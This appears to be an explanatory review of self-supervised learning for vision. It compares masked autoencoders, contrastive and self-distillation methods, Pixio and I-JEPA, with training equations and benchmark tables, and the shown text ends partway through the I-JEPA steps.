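# Self-supervised learning from video and masked images as a route to general visual representations

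## What problem does this learning address, and how are its results measured?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data by giving it a task whose answers are already in the data. For images and video, the task is often to predict something hidden, such as missing patches of a photograph, missing regions of a video or the next frame. Researchers usually want the representation the network learns from this task, rather than the predictions themselves. They hope to use it to recognise objects, trace outlines or judge distances with far fewer labelled examples than a network trained from scratch would need.

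### What labels cost

Supervised learning, the older method, needs a person to label every training image. Its standard dataset, ImageNet-1K, holds about 1.28 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. In their survey of the field, *Masked Image Modeling*, Hondru, Croitoru and colleagues (2025) describe such labelling as laborious and expensive work for a team of annotators.

Larger networks increase the need for labelled images. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained networks of several sizes on labelled images. With ImageNet-1K alone, a network of 307 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did worse than one of 86 million. The larger network showed its full advantage only on JFT, an in-house Google collection of 303 million labelled images. Better training recipes later removed the deficit but gave the larger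 network only a slight lead. Using ImageNet-1K labels only, He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, reached 82.3% accuracy with the smaller network and 82.6% with the larger.

A label also carries little information. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) points out that a label often reduces a whole picture to one concept from a fixed list. If a photo shows a dog on a beach, the label "beagle" leaves out the beach, the dog's posture and its distance from the camera.

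Unlabelled images, meanwhile, are plentiful. Meta drew the training set for its image encoder DINOv3 from roughly 17 billion public Instagram images, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), a medical imaging paper that builds on DINO encoders. Meta trained its video encoder V-JEPA 2 on about 22 million samples, according to *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026). *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) notes that fields such as histopathology and astronomy also accumulate many images, often without captions or labels.

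### Pretrain, then adapt

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, an encoder learns from unlabelled images or video. The encoder is the network that turns a picture into features, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that together represent the picture. In the second stage, the system learns a downstream task, such as classification or depth estimation, from a much smaller labelled set. Any parts that only the pretraining task needed are discarded.

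Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, list the ways people use this recipe. The labels in the second stage may cover the whole pretraining set, a small share of it, or a different, usually smaller dataset. Some users skip the second stage and cluster or search the features directly.

The two stages can also be combined. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Munia, Nayla and colleagues, 2026) compared two-stage training with joint training, which optimises the self-supervised and supervised objectives at once. Across eight methods, joint training was more efficient and still performed well with few labels, while two-stage training was more reliable in specialised domains. The networks were mostly small, so the result may not carry over to large encoders. Joint training also gives up the main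 practical advantage of pretraining, that one encoder, trained once, can serve many tasks.

A general representation supports tasks that its makers did not train it for, ideally while the encoder stays frozen (its weights are fixed). This is difficult because some tasks need features that stay the same when the input changes, while others need features that reflect the change. For example, where a dog stands is irrelevant to classifying its breed but matters for estimating depth. Siméoni and colleagues found that in long training runs of large encoders, the objective of high-level understanding could conflict with preserving detail in the features of individual patches.

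### One image through a Vision Transformer

Most of the encoders in this line of work are Vision Transformers (ViTs), the design that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The ViT cuts it into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, which gives

$$N = \frac{224 \times 224}{16 \times 16} = 196$$

patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector, the patch's token, which in the Base model also happens to have 768 entries. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence, since otherwise nothing would record where a patch came from. Usually it also puts one extra token in front, the class token, which belongs to no patch and can gather information about the whole image.

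The 197 tokens now pass through a stack of identical blocks, 12 of them in the Base model. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for all the tokens entering block $\ell$, the block computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN rescales each token. MSA is self-attention, in which each token receives a mixture of information from all the tokens, weighted by how well their contents match. A patch of ear can therefore receive information from a patch of tail on the far side of the picture. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The MSA and MLP steps each add their result to the token's previous value.

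The network outputs 197 vectors. The class token, or the average of the patch tokens, represents the whole image, and the individual patch tokens describe its regions. The design makes few assumptions about images. The network has to learn even which patches are neighbours from data, which helps explain why it needs so many training images. It also accepts any number of tokens, so a training method can leave some patches out, and for video the tokens can represent small blocks of space and time.

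Names such as ViT-L/16 give the model's size and the width of its patches in pixels. Small (S) has about 21 million parameters, Base (B) 86 million, Large (L) 307 million and Huge (H) 632 million; g and G are larger. Smaller patches capture more detail but slow the model down. Caron and colleagues measured a ViT-S at 1,007 images per second with 16-pixel patches and 180 with 8-pixel patches, which produce 785 tokens per image.

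### Learning by comparing views

Masked autoencoders hide patches of an image and reconstruct their pixels. The main competing label-free methods compare altered copies of images, called views, without hiding any patches.

Contrastive learning pulls together the features of two views of one image and pushes apart those of different images. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each of the $N$ images in a training batch yields two views through random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder and a small extra network turn each view into a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, training minimises

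$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches, and the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. With 4,096 images, each view has one partner to find among 8,190 impostors. The choice of alterations matters a great deal. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so without colour distortion the network can match them by their colours and learn little about objects.

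Self-distillation does not need negative examples. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on another view of the same image. The teacher receives only large crops while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. Both networks output a probability distribution, and the loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k P_t^{(k)} \log P_s^{(k)}$ between the teacher's distribution $P_t$ and the student's $P_s$. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's, updated after each step as $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1. The networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. DINO avoids this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs,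 which stops one entry from dominating, and by sharpening them, which stops them from becoming uniform.

### Five ways to score an encoder

Pretraining produces features, which must be turned into answers before accuracy can be measured. Classification is usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the system's first choice is correct. The common methods for turning features into answers differ in how much is trained on top of the encoder.

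The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) method classifies images without learning any parameters. It stores the features of the labelled training images, finds the k closest to a new image and chooses its label by a vote among theirs. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs.

A linear probe trains a single linear layer on frozen features, which adds about 769,000 parameters for a ViT-B and 1,000 classes. The input features vary between papers. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) feeds the probe the average of the last layer's patch tokens, while *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) joins the class tokens of the last four layers for a ViT-S.

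An attentive probe also leaves the encoder frozen, but it learns how much weight to give each patch. The simplest version learns a query vector $u$, computes the weights $a = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u)$, where the columns of $X$ are the patch tokens, and passes the weighted average $Xa$ to a linear layer. Some versions are much larger. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses a probe with four transformer blocks, a third as many as a ViT-B.

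Fine-tuning trains the encoder's weights further on the labelled data, so it measures how good a starting point pretraining provides. The term is used loosely, and Munia and colleagues also apply it to setups in which the encoder stays frozen.

Low-shot evaluation restricts the labels, commonly to 10% or 1% of the training set. For ImageNet-1K, 1% is about 13 images per class. The encoder can be frozen or fine-tuned. Of the five evaluation methods, this one tests most directly whether pretraining reduces the need for labels.

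### Why the rankings disagree

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) evaluates many encoders with several of these methods. The four below are all ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-1K without labels. The figures are top-1 accuracies on ImageNet-1K, in per cent. The fine-tuning figures come from each encoder's original paper, which used its own settings.

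| Encoder | Pretraining task | k-NN | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | reconstruct hidden patches | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| SimMIM | reconstruct hidden patches | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| DINO | self-distillation | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| iBOT | self-distillation plus hidden patches | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |

DINO beats the masked autoencoder (MAE) by 30 points under k-NN evaluation but trails it by 0.8 points after fine-tuning. SimMIM scores very poorly on the left side of the table but ranks second on the right.

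Part of the explanation is that DINO and MAE store image information in different places. DINO's loss acts on the class token, so training makes that token summarize the image. A reconstruction loss such as MAE's acts on patches and doesn't reward combining their information in one place. An attentive probe combines it after training, which is why the probe adds 7.9 points for MAE and only 0.5 for DINO.

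An encoder may also capture information in a form that a linear layer cannot read. Kaiming He and colleagues took a ViT-L pretrained as a masked autoencoder, which scored 73.5% with a linear probe, and retrained only its last block. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. MoCo v3, a contrastive encoder, had a higher linear-probe score but was less accurate than the masked autoencoder when they tuned one or more blocks of each.

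A more mundane cause is the scale of the features. If some entries of the feature vector vary far more than others, they dominate the distances that k-NN relies on. Marks and colleagues found that normalising the features greatly helped some encoders, especially masked ones, but made no significant difference for others. *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (2023) likewise reports that a normalisation step before the linear layer resolves the inconsistency between k-NN and linear scores.

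Researchers disagree about which evaluation method to trust. Kaiming He and colleagues found that linear-probe and fine-tuning results were largely uncorrelated across the design variants they tested, and argued that linear probes miss strong non-linear features. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), their paper brought fine-tuning back as a main measure. Marks and colleagues compared 26 pretrained models and found that linear probing on ImageNet was on average the best predictor of how the models would rank on other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels was better at predicting fine-tuning results on those datasets. Both findings can hold, because a method that predicts well on average across many models can still be badly wrong about one family of them. Fine-tuning on all 1.28 million labels also makes models harder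 to tell apart, since it narrows a 62-point spread under k-NN to 1.2 points.

Scores are comparable only when they are obtained in the same way. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tested ViT-L/16 encoders with both linear and attentive probes. With the linear probe, iBOT scored 80.3 and MAE 75.5. With the attentive probe, iBOT scored 79.2 and MAE 79.5. Comparing MAE's attentive score with another encoder's linear score would therefore give MAE a four-point advantage that comes from the probe. Patch size and image resolution also complicate comparisons. Patches of 14 pixels instead of 16 give the encoder about 30% more tokens, and *V-JEPA 2* raises the resolution to 512 pixels when it tests one of its encoders on ImageNet.

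### The recurring benchmarks

Five datasets come up again and again.

- ImageNet-1K tests the recognition of the main object in a photograph, scored by top-1 accuracy.
- Kinetics-400 consists of short video clips of 400 human actions, many of them recognisable from a single frame, because a pool gives away swimming.
- Something-Something-v2 shows people handling everyday objects, with classes such as moving something up or moving it down, so the answer depends on motion.
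- ADE20K asks for segmentation, a class for every pixel of a scene. Its score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over classes.
- NYUv2 asks for the distance to every point in photographs of indoor scenes; the usual score is an error, so lower is better.

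## How does a network learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image?

A network has to use the visible parts of a photograph to fill in a missing part. It can fill a small gap by copying the nearby colours, which teaches it little, but a good guess at a large gap depends on what the picture shows. Much of the research on this kind of training has tried to make the task hard enough that copying fails, while leaving enough of the image for a sensible guess.

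### From damaged images to masked words

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from those features. A network trained just to rebuild its input may learn only to compress it. The denoising autoencoder, introduced in 2008, has a harder task because it must restore the original image from a damaged copy.

In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) argued that this damage was usually so local that repairing it took little understanding of the scene. They removed regions covering up to a quarter of the image and trained a convolutional network, the standard design of the time, to fill them in. When the hole was a fixed square in the centre, the network learned low-level features tied to the square's border, which generalised poorly to whole images. Holes in random positions worked much better.

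The filled-in regions were blurry because several fillings are usually plausible, and predicting their average minimizes expected squared error but smooths away fine texture. Pathak and colleagues sharpened the results with a second loss that rewarded realistic-looking output. They left open whether a network needs to generate accurate pixels to learn good features.

Meanwhile, hiding part of the input had become a standard way to train language models. Google's BERT, from 2018, learned by predicting about 15% of the words in a text from the rest. In 2020 Chen, Radford and colleagues brought this approach back to images in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. Their network, iGPT, treats an image as a sequence of pixels and predicts either the next pixel or a hidden 15% of them. Attention over individual pixels takes a lot of computation, so they shrank the images to at most 64 by 64 pixels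 and reduced the colours to a palette of 512. The largest next-pixel model, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached 72.0% on ImageNet with a linear probe. SimCLR, the contrastive method, reached 76.5% with 375 million parameters.

Kaiming He and colleagues suggested why predicting hidden parts of the input had worked better for text than for images. Words carry a lot of information, so predicting even a few missing ones is difficult. Images are highly redundant, and a network can often guess a missing patch from its neighbours without recognising anything. Pixels are also only colours, without the meaning that words have, so a network trained to output them may learn features that are too low-level for recognition. Their masked autoencoder (MAE), published in 2021, hides most of the image so that neighbouring patches give less help. It also leaves predicting the pixels to a separate decoder,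 so that the encoder can learn higher-level features.

### The masked autoencoder, step by step

Take the 224-pixel photograph from the previous section, with its 196 patches.

1. The network turns the patches into tokens with position embeddings, as in any ViT.
2. The training program shuffles the tokens at random and removes the last 75% of the list. This leaves 49 visible patches and hides 147.
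3. The encoder, an ordinary ViT, processes only the 49 visible tokens.
4. The program adds 147 copies of a mask token, a single learned vector that marks a missing patch, and puts all 196 tokens back in their original order. It adds position embeddings again, since the mask tokens would otherwise carry no information about their place in the image.
5. The decoder, a small transformer with eight blocks, processes the full set. Its last layer outputs 768 numbers for each patch, one for every colour value.

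The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the 768 true values of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the decoder's prediction, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{768\,|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2 .$$

The training loss includes only errors on hidden patches. When He and colleagues also included errors on visible patches, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. A variant of the method normalises each target patch by subtracting the mean of its pixels and dividing by their standard deviation, so the network predicts the pattern within the patch rather than its overall brightness. This raised the fine-tuned accuracy of a ViT-L from 84.9% to 85.4%.

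After pretraining, users discard the decoder and give the encoder complete images.

Leaving hidden patches out of the encoder saves a great deal of computation. Self-attention compares every token with every other, which, ignoring the class token, makes 196² = 38,416 pairs for the whole image but only 49² = 2,401 for the visible quarter, one sixteenth as many. The other parts of each block process tokens separately, so they need a quarter of the computation. The decoder handles all 196 tokens, but it needs less than a tenth of the encoder's computation per token.

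He and colleagues compared this design with one that also passes mask tokens through the encoder. Pretraining a ViT-L for 800 epochs (passes through the dataset) took 15.4 hours instead of 42.4 on the same hardware. The faster design was also more accurate, by 0.7 points after fine-tuning and by 14 points with a linear probe. They suggest that the other encoder probably did worse because it was trained on inputs full of mask tokens, which complete images don't contain.

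### How much to hide, and in what pattern

The mask ratio is the share of patches hidden from the encoder. Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained a ViT-L at ten ratios and measured its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Six of these ratios are enough to show how accuracy varied.

| Mask ratio | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.2 | 54.6 |
| 40% | 84.7 | 67.0 |
| 60% | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| 75% | 84.9 | 73.5 |
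| 80% | 84.5 | 71.8 |
| 90% | 83.0 | 66.1 |

The best masking ratios are far above BERT's 15%, and above the 20% to 50% used in earlier work on images. The ratio affects accuracy much less with fine-tuning than with a linear probe, and even the worst fine-tuning result beats the 82.5% accuracy of the same network trained from scratch with labels.

The pattern of the mask matters too. One alternative keeps one patch in every four on a regular grid, so every hidden patch is near a visible one. The reconstructions were sharper, but linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 66.0%, so sharper reconstructions don't necessarily mean better features. Removing 75% of the image in large blocks made the task harder and the reconstructions blurrier, and accuracy was 63.9%.

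MAE depends much less than contrastive learning on random alterations to the training images. Random cropping was enough, and colour distortion, which is essential to SimCLR, slightly lowered accuracy. Even with no random alterations, the fine-tuned ViT-L reached 84.0% accuracy. The new random mask at each step already gives the network a different problem each time it processes the same image.

In 2021, a ViT-H with 14-pixel patches, pretrained as an MAE and fine-tuned on 448-pixel images, reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The previous best for a method that used only ImageNet-1K data was 87.1%. Pretraining helped larger networks more, adding 1.3 points over training from scratch for a ViT-B, 3.3 for a ViT-L and 3.8 for a ViT-H. On COCO, a benchmark for finding and outlining objects, a ViT-L pretrained as an MAE scored 53.3 for detection, against 49.3 for one pretrained with ImageNet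 labels.

### Pixels, codes or edges?

A few months before MAE, *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) argued that predicting pixels wastes a network's capacity on fine detail and short-range patterns. In BEiT, the network instead predicts a code for each hidden patch, chosen from a set of 8,192 that serves as a vocabulary, like the words of a language. A separate network, the tokenizer, assigns each patch its code. OpenAI had trained this tokenizer for its image generator DALL-E, as part of an autoencoder that rebuilds pictures from such codes.

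BEiT hides about 40% of the patches, in blocks of at least 16, and replaces them with a mask embedding. The encoder processes visible and hidden positions together, and a classifier predicts the code $z_i$ of each hidden patch from the encoder's output. Training minimises $-\sum_{i \in M} \log p(z_i \mid \tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the masked image and $M$ is the set of hidden patches. When Bao and colleagues had the model predict raw pixels instead of codes, a ViT-B's fine-tuned accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.0%, below the 81.8% of a comparable network trained from scratch.

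Later tests did not support this seemingly strong case against pixels. Kaiming He and colleagues used the same codes as targets in MAE and found no advantage over normalised pixels: 83.6% for both with a ViT-B, 85.7% for codes against 85.9% for pixels with a ViT-L, and 86.9% for both with a ViT-H. The codes also required a tokenizer that had to be trained separately on 250 million images.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, came to a similar conclusion with a design closer to BEiT's, in that mask tokens also go through the encoder. SimMIM hides 60% of the image in 32-by-32-pixel squares and predicts raw colours with a single linear layer, using absolute instead of squared error. In tests on Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, predicting pixels gave 82.8% accuracy and predicting BEiT's codes gave 82.7%.

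Xie and colleagues also found that, at a mask ratio of 60%, accuracy rose from 82.0% with hidden squares 4 pixels wide to 82.8% with squares 32 pixels wide. Small squares allowed a more detailed reconstruction but gave worse features, probably because the network could rely on nearby pixels. The average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one predicted accuracy fairly well, and distances of about 10 to 20 pixels worked best. Adding the visible pixels to the loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, twice the drop that He and colleagues measured.

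Fine detail in the target seems to matter little for classification. SimMIM reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet even with a target of the whole image shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded instead that fine detail is useful, because simplifying each target patch to its 96 main components lowered fine-tuned accuracy by 0.3 points. These differences are small, and ImageNet accuracy is a poor test of whether features contain fine detail.

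The third kind of target is a summary of edges. *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduced MaskFeat, which predicts histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description that researchers used for object recognition long before ViTs. To compute these histograms, a program subtracts neighbouring pixels to find the direction and strength of the change at each point. It then divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, adds up the strengths in each cell separately for nine ranges of direction, and scales each histogram to unit length. With separate histograms for red, green and blue, a 16-by-16-pixel patch yields 4 × 9 × 3 = 108 numbers instead of 768 pixel values.

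Wei and colleagues compared reconstruction targets using the same recipe, pretraining a ViT-B for 300 epochs. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 82.5% with raw pixels, 82.8% with BEiT's codes, 83.6% with edge histograms and up to 84.0% with features from another trained network. Edge histograms avoid some of the unfair penalties that come with predicting pixels. For example, if the network correctly infers a hidden balloon but guesses red when it was black, the pixel loss is large even though the shape is right.

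Without the last scaling step, the histograms scored only 82.2%, worse than raw pixels. This step removes local differences in brightness and contrast, much as MAE's normalisation of each patch does. Edge histograms may therefore work better than pixels largely because they discard differences in lighting.

Wei and colleagues followed BEiT's general procedure and used its blockwise masks, yet their pixel-trained network beat that of Bao and colleagues by 1.5 points. So most of the gap between codes and pixels in the original BEiT results probably came from details of its training recipe.

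With full training, the four methods end up close together. The last two columns give top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K after fine-tuning.

| Method | Predicts | Hidden share | Encoder input | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | codes | 40% | visible patches and mask tokens | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| SimMIM | raw pixels | 60% | visible patches and mask tokens | 83.8 | not tested |
| MaskFeat | edge histograms | 40% | visible patches and mask tokens | 84.0 | 85.7 |
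| MAE | normalised pixels | 75% | visible patches only | 83.6 | 85.9 |

MAE's lasting advantage over the other methods is that it takes less compute to train. *BEiT v2* (2022) still uses codes, but it trains its tokenizer to reproduce another network's features, so the codes no longer have to describe pixels.

### Pixio, a masked autoencoder for web-scale data

By 2025 most people who wanted a ready-made self-supervised encoder chose one from the DINO family, while MAE mainly served as a starting point for fine-tuning. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how far pixel prediction could go with a comparable amount of data. Their model, Pixio, which appeared in December 2025, keeps MAE's loss, its 75% mask ratio and its practice of encoding only the visible patches, but makes three changes to the design and one to the data.

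The first change is a deeper decoder, with 32 blocks instead of eight. Yang and colleagues suspected that MAE's small decoder was too weak to produce pixels alone, so the last blocks of the encoder did part of the job and learned less useful features. In a ViT-H pretrained on the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K, the deeper decoder raised k-NN accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 35.3% to 55.8% and the segmentation score on ADE20K from 35.8 to 40.4. A decoder can also be too strong, in which case it may learn to do the encoder's work. With 768 numbers per token instead of 512, going from 16 blocks to 48 cut k-NN accuracy from 58.3% to 32.0%.

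Pixio also hides larger pieces. MAE picks patches one at a time, so a hidden patch often has a visible neighbour that the network can copy from. Hiding squares of 2 × 2 patches, with MAE's original decoder and the same mask ratio, raised k-NN accuracy from 35.3% to 54.3% and cut the depth error on NYUv2 from 0.431 to 0.362. The final model uses squares of 4 × 4 patches. Its training images are 256 pixels wide and contain 16 such squares, four of which go to the encoder. Squares of 8 × 8 patches gave poor results, presumably because the visible patches gave too little information about the hidden ones.

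This differs from the poor result that He and colleagues got from block masking, but they used BEiT's scheme, in which the smallest blocks are about 4 × 4 patches, and tested it with the shallow decoder. Both findings fit Xie and colleagues' observation that moderately large distances help and very large ones hurt. It is less clear whether 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 squares are better. Yang and colleagues report that smaller squares are better for depth and larger ones for segmentation, but their figures do not show this consistently. With the 32-block decoder at its standard width and a 75% ratio, the smaller squares were better for both.

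The third change gives the encoder several class tokens instead of one, on the grounds that a single vector cannot hold everything about an image, from its objects to its style and camera position. No loss is applied directly to these tokens. They learn because the patches exchange information with them and the decoder can use them. Going from one token to four raised k-NN accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1% but hardly changed the depth and segmentation results. Eight tokens did no better than four in this test, though the final model has eight.

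### Two billion images, sorted by difficulty

Pixio is trained on 2 billion images from the web. Unfiltered web collections contain many product photographs and pictures of text. To filter theirs, Yang and colleagues first trained a Pixio model on the raw collection and recorded its reconstruction loss $l_i$ on each image. They then drew a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each image and kept the image if $l_i \geq u$, so an image with a loss of 0.2 had a 20% chance of being kept. This removed most pictures of products on white backgrounds, which are easy to reconstruct. Pictures of text are hard to reconstruct, but a model learns little about scenes from them, so a second filter targeted them by removing images with little variety of colour.

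They trained the same network on several collections, each time for about 5 billion image presentations.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet-1K k-NN | NYUv2 error | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1.3 million) | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 75.2 | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| YFCC (99 million) | 59.2 | 0.345 | 44.6 |
| Web images, unsorted (2 billion) | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 |
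| Web images, sorted (2 billion) | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 |

Sorting clearly helped on all three measures. The ImageNet scores in the first column need caution, because they depend heavily on whether the pretraining set included ImageNet-like photographs. Pretraining on ImageNet itself, without labels, scored 18 points higher on ImageNet than pretraining on the sorted web images, but did worse on both other tasks.

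Pixio improved because of its design changes as well as its web images. On the same 2 billion sorted images, the original MAE design reached 37.9% k-NN accuracy, a depth error of 0.392 and 37.2 on ADE20K. A version with all three design changes, using 2 × 2 squares and four class tokens, reached 59.5%, 0.321 and 46.8. Because the data and encoder size were the same, this comparison is the clearest evidence that MAE's design had been limiting pixel prediction.

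Yang and colleagues also list changes that did not help. Varying the mask ratio or the size of the squares during training brought no clear gain. A loss that pushed the class tokens apart made training unstable and severely reduced ImageNet accuracy. Adding visible patches to the reconstruction loss made the features substantially worse, which matches the earlier findings for MAE and SimMIM.

### Pixio against MAE and the DINO encoders

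The largest Pixio encoder has 5.4 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues used a smaller model, Pixio-H, with 631 million parameters, for most comparisons. They trained it by distillation, teaching it to match the large model's features rather than to reconstruct pixels. The main model they compared it with, DINOv3-H+, has 841 million parameters and was also distilled from a larger model.

In the tests below, the encoder stays frozen. The DPT head is a trainable network that combines features from four of the encoder's layers, and the linear head is a single layer. KITTI consists of street scenes recorded from a car.

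| Encoder | NYUv2 error, DPT | NYUv2 error, linear | KITTI error, DPT | ADE20K mIoU, DPT | ADE20K mIoU, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-H | 0.465 | 0.595 | 2.740 | 37.6 | 35.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 0.355 | 0.560 | 2.424 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| DINOv3-H+ | 0.320 | 0.559 | 2.386 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| Pixio-H | 0.268 | 0.366 | 2.210 | 53.6 | 50.2 |

Pixio is strongest at depth estimation. Its error on NYUv2 is 16% below DINOv3's with the DPT head and 35% below with the linear head. The larger gap with the simpler head suggests that distance can be read more directly from Pixio's features. The 5.4-billion-parameter teacher does better still, with an error of 0.238, so the advantage did not come from distillation. In segmentation, Pixio and DINOv3 perform about equally well. On satellite images from the LoveDA dataset, Pixio is 0.6 points behind with the DPT head and 1.2 ahead with the linear head.

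The results are more mixed when the test scenes come from unfamiliar datasets. Yang and colleagues trained each encoder together with a DPT head on five synthetic datasets, then tested depth estimation on real and animated scenes from other sources. Pixio had the lowest relative error on NYUv2, at 0.041 against DINOv3's 0.044, and on the indoor and outdoor parts of DIODE. Its error was higher on KITTI, at 0.083 against 0.081 for DINOv3 and 0.074 for the largest DINOv2, and on the animated film Sintel, at 0.535 against DINOv3's 0.393.

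Yang and colleagues attribute the KITTI result to training data, because DINOv2's training set included more than a million street images and Pixio's had no such addition. That is plausible, since Pixio does best on KITTI when the depth head can train on KITTI itself, but it does not explain the Sintel result.

Pixio also did well at reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from two photographs. On ScanNet++, a set of indoor scans, it scored 80.5 for recovering the camera positions, against 68.5 for DINOv3 and 73.2 for DINOv2-L. Pixio did better than DINOv3 even though it learned from single images, while DINOv3 trains on several views of each picture. Those views all come from one photograph, so matching them doesn't directly teach a network how a scene looks from another position. On two other datasets, however, DINOv3 or even MAE estimated the scale of the scene slightly better than Pixio.

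Pixio had the highest average score, 78.4, on CortexBench, a collection of robot control tasks. R3M, an encoder built for robotics, averaged 77.2, and DINOv3 averaged 75.3. R3M did better than Pixio in two of the four task groups.

Recognising objects remains Pixio's weak point. On ImageNet-1K, the 5.4-billion-parameter model reaches 68.4% k-NN accuracy and Pixio-H reaches 63.2%, while the original DINO scores 76.1% with only a ViT-B. Pixio also trails DINOv3 with a linear probe, though the gap shrinks considerably after fine-tuning the last encoder block. Part of the deficit comes from the data. DINO trained on ImageNet, and according to Yang and colleagues, repeated ImageNet pictures make up about 10% of DINOv3's training data. Their own experiments support this explanation, because pretraining on ImageNet had a large effect. They did not train the final model with ImageNet added, so how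 much of the gap it would close is unknown.

Pixio's wins over DINOv3 also do not isolate the effect of predicting pixels, because the two models differ in training images and size as well. But Pixio's results do show that a network can learn strong features for depth and segmentation by reconstructing pixels, without comparing views of an image.

Yang and colleagues consider masking itself a limitation. The network can copy from the visible parts of the image if the mask hides too little, but has to guess if it hides too much. Hiding more also makes the input look even less like the complete images that the encoder will later process. They propose using video instead, where the network can learn by predicting the next frame, without masking any images.

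## What changes when the target is a feature instead of a pixel?

Some details of a photograph can't be inferred from the rest of it. If a mask covers part of a lawn, the surrounding grass makes it clear that the hidden part is also grass, but not where each blade lies. A pixel loss penalizes every misplaced blade, so the network may use capacity on detail it cannot predict. In latent prediction, the network instead predicts features, the vectors that an encoder would output for the hidden patches. If those features represent the lawn but not the position of each blade, the network can predict them from the visible context.

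Feature targets come from an encoder that has to be trained. MaskFeat's most accurate variant used a pretrained encoder, but in most latent prediction methods the network learns to predict features produced by a slowly updated copy of itself. The second approach is harder to keep stable than predicting pixels, because the network can make the task easier by making its own features less informative.

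### I-JEPA, step by step

An early method of this kind, data2vec (2022), worked for images, speech and text. Its target for each hidden patch is an average over the last several layers of the copy. Much of the later work on images builds instead on I-JEPA, which Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023) presented in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*.

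1. The target encoder, a ViT, processes the complete image and outputs one vector for each patch.
2. The training program picks four rectangular target blocks at random, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, or about 29 to 39 patches. It cuts them out of the target encoder's output and not out of the image, so each target vector already contains information from the whole picture.
3. The program picks a large context block, covering at least 85% of the image, and removes every patch that falls in a target block. About a quarter of the image remains on average, much as in MAE.
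4. The context encoder, a ViT of the same design, processes only these visible patches.
5. The predictor, a narrower ViT, receives the context encoder's output and a mask token for each patch of one target block, with its position. It outputs a predicted vector for each of those patches, and runs once per block.

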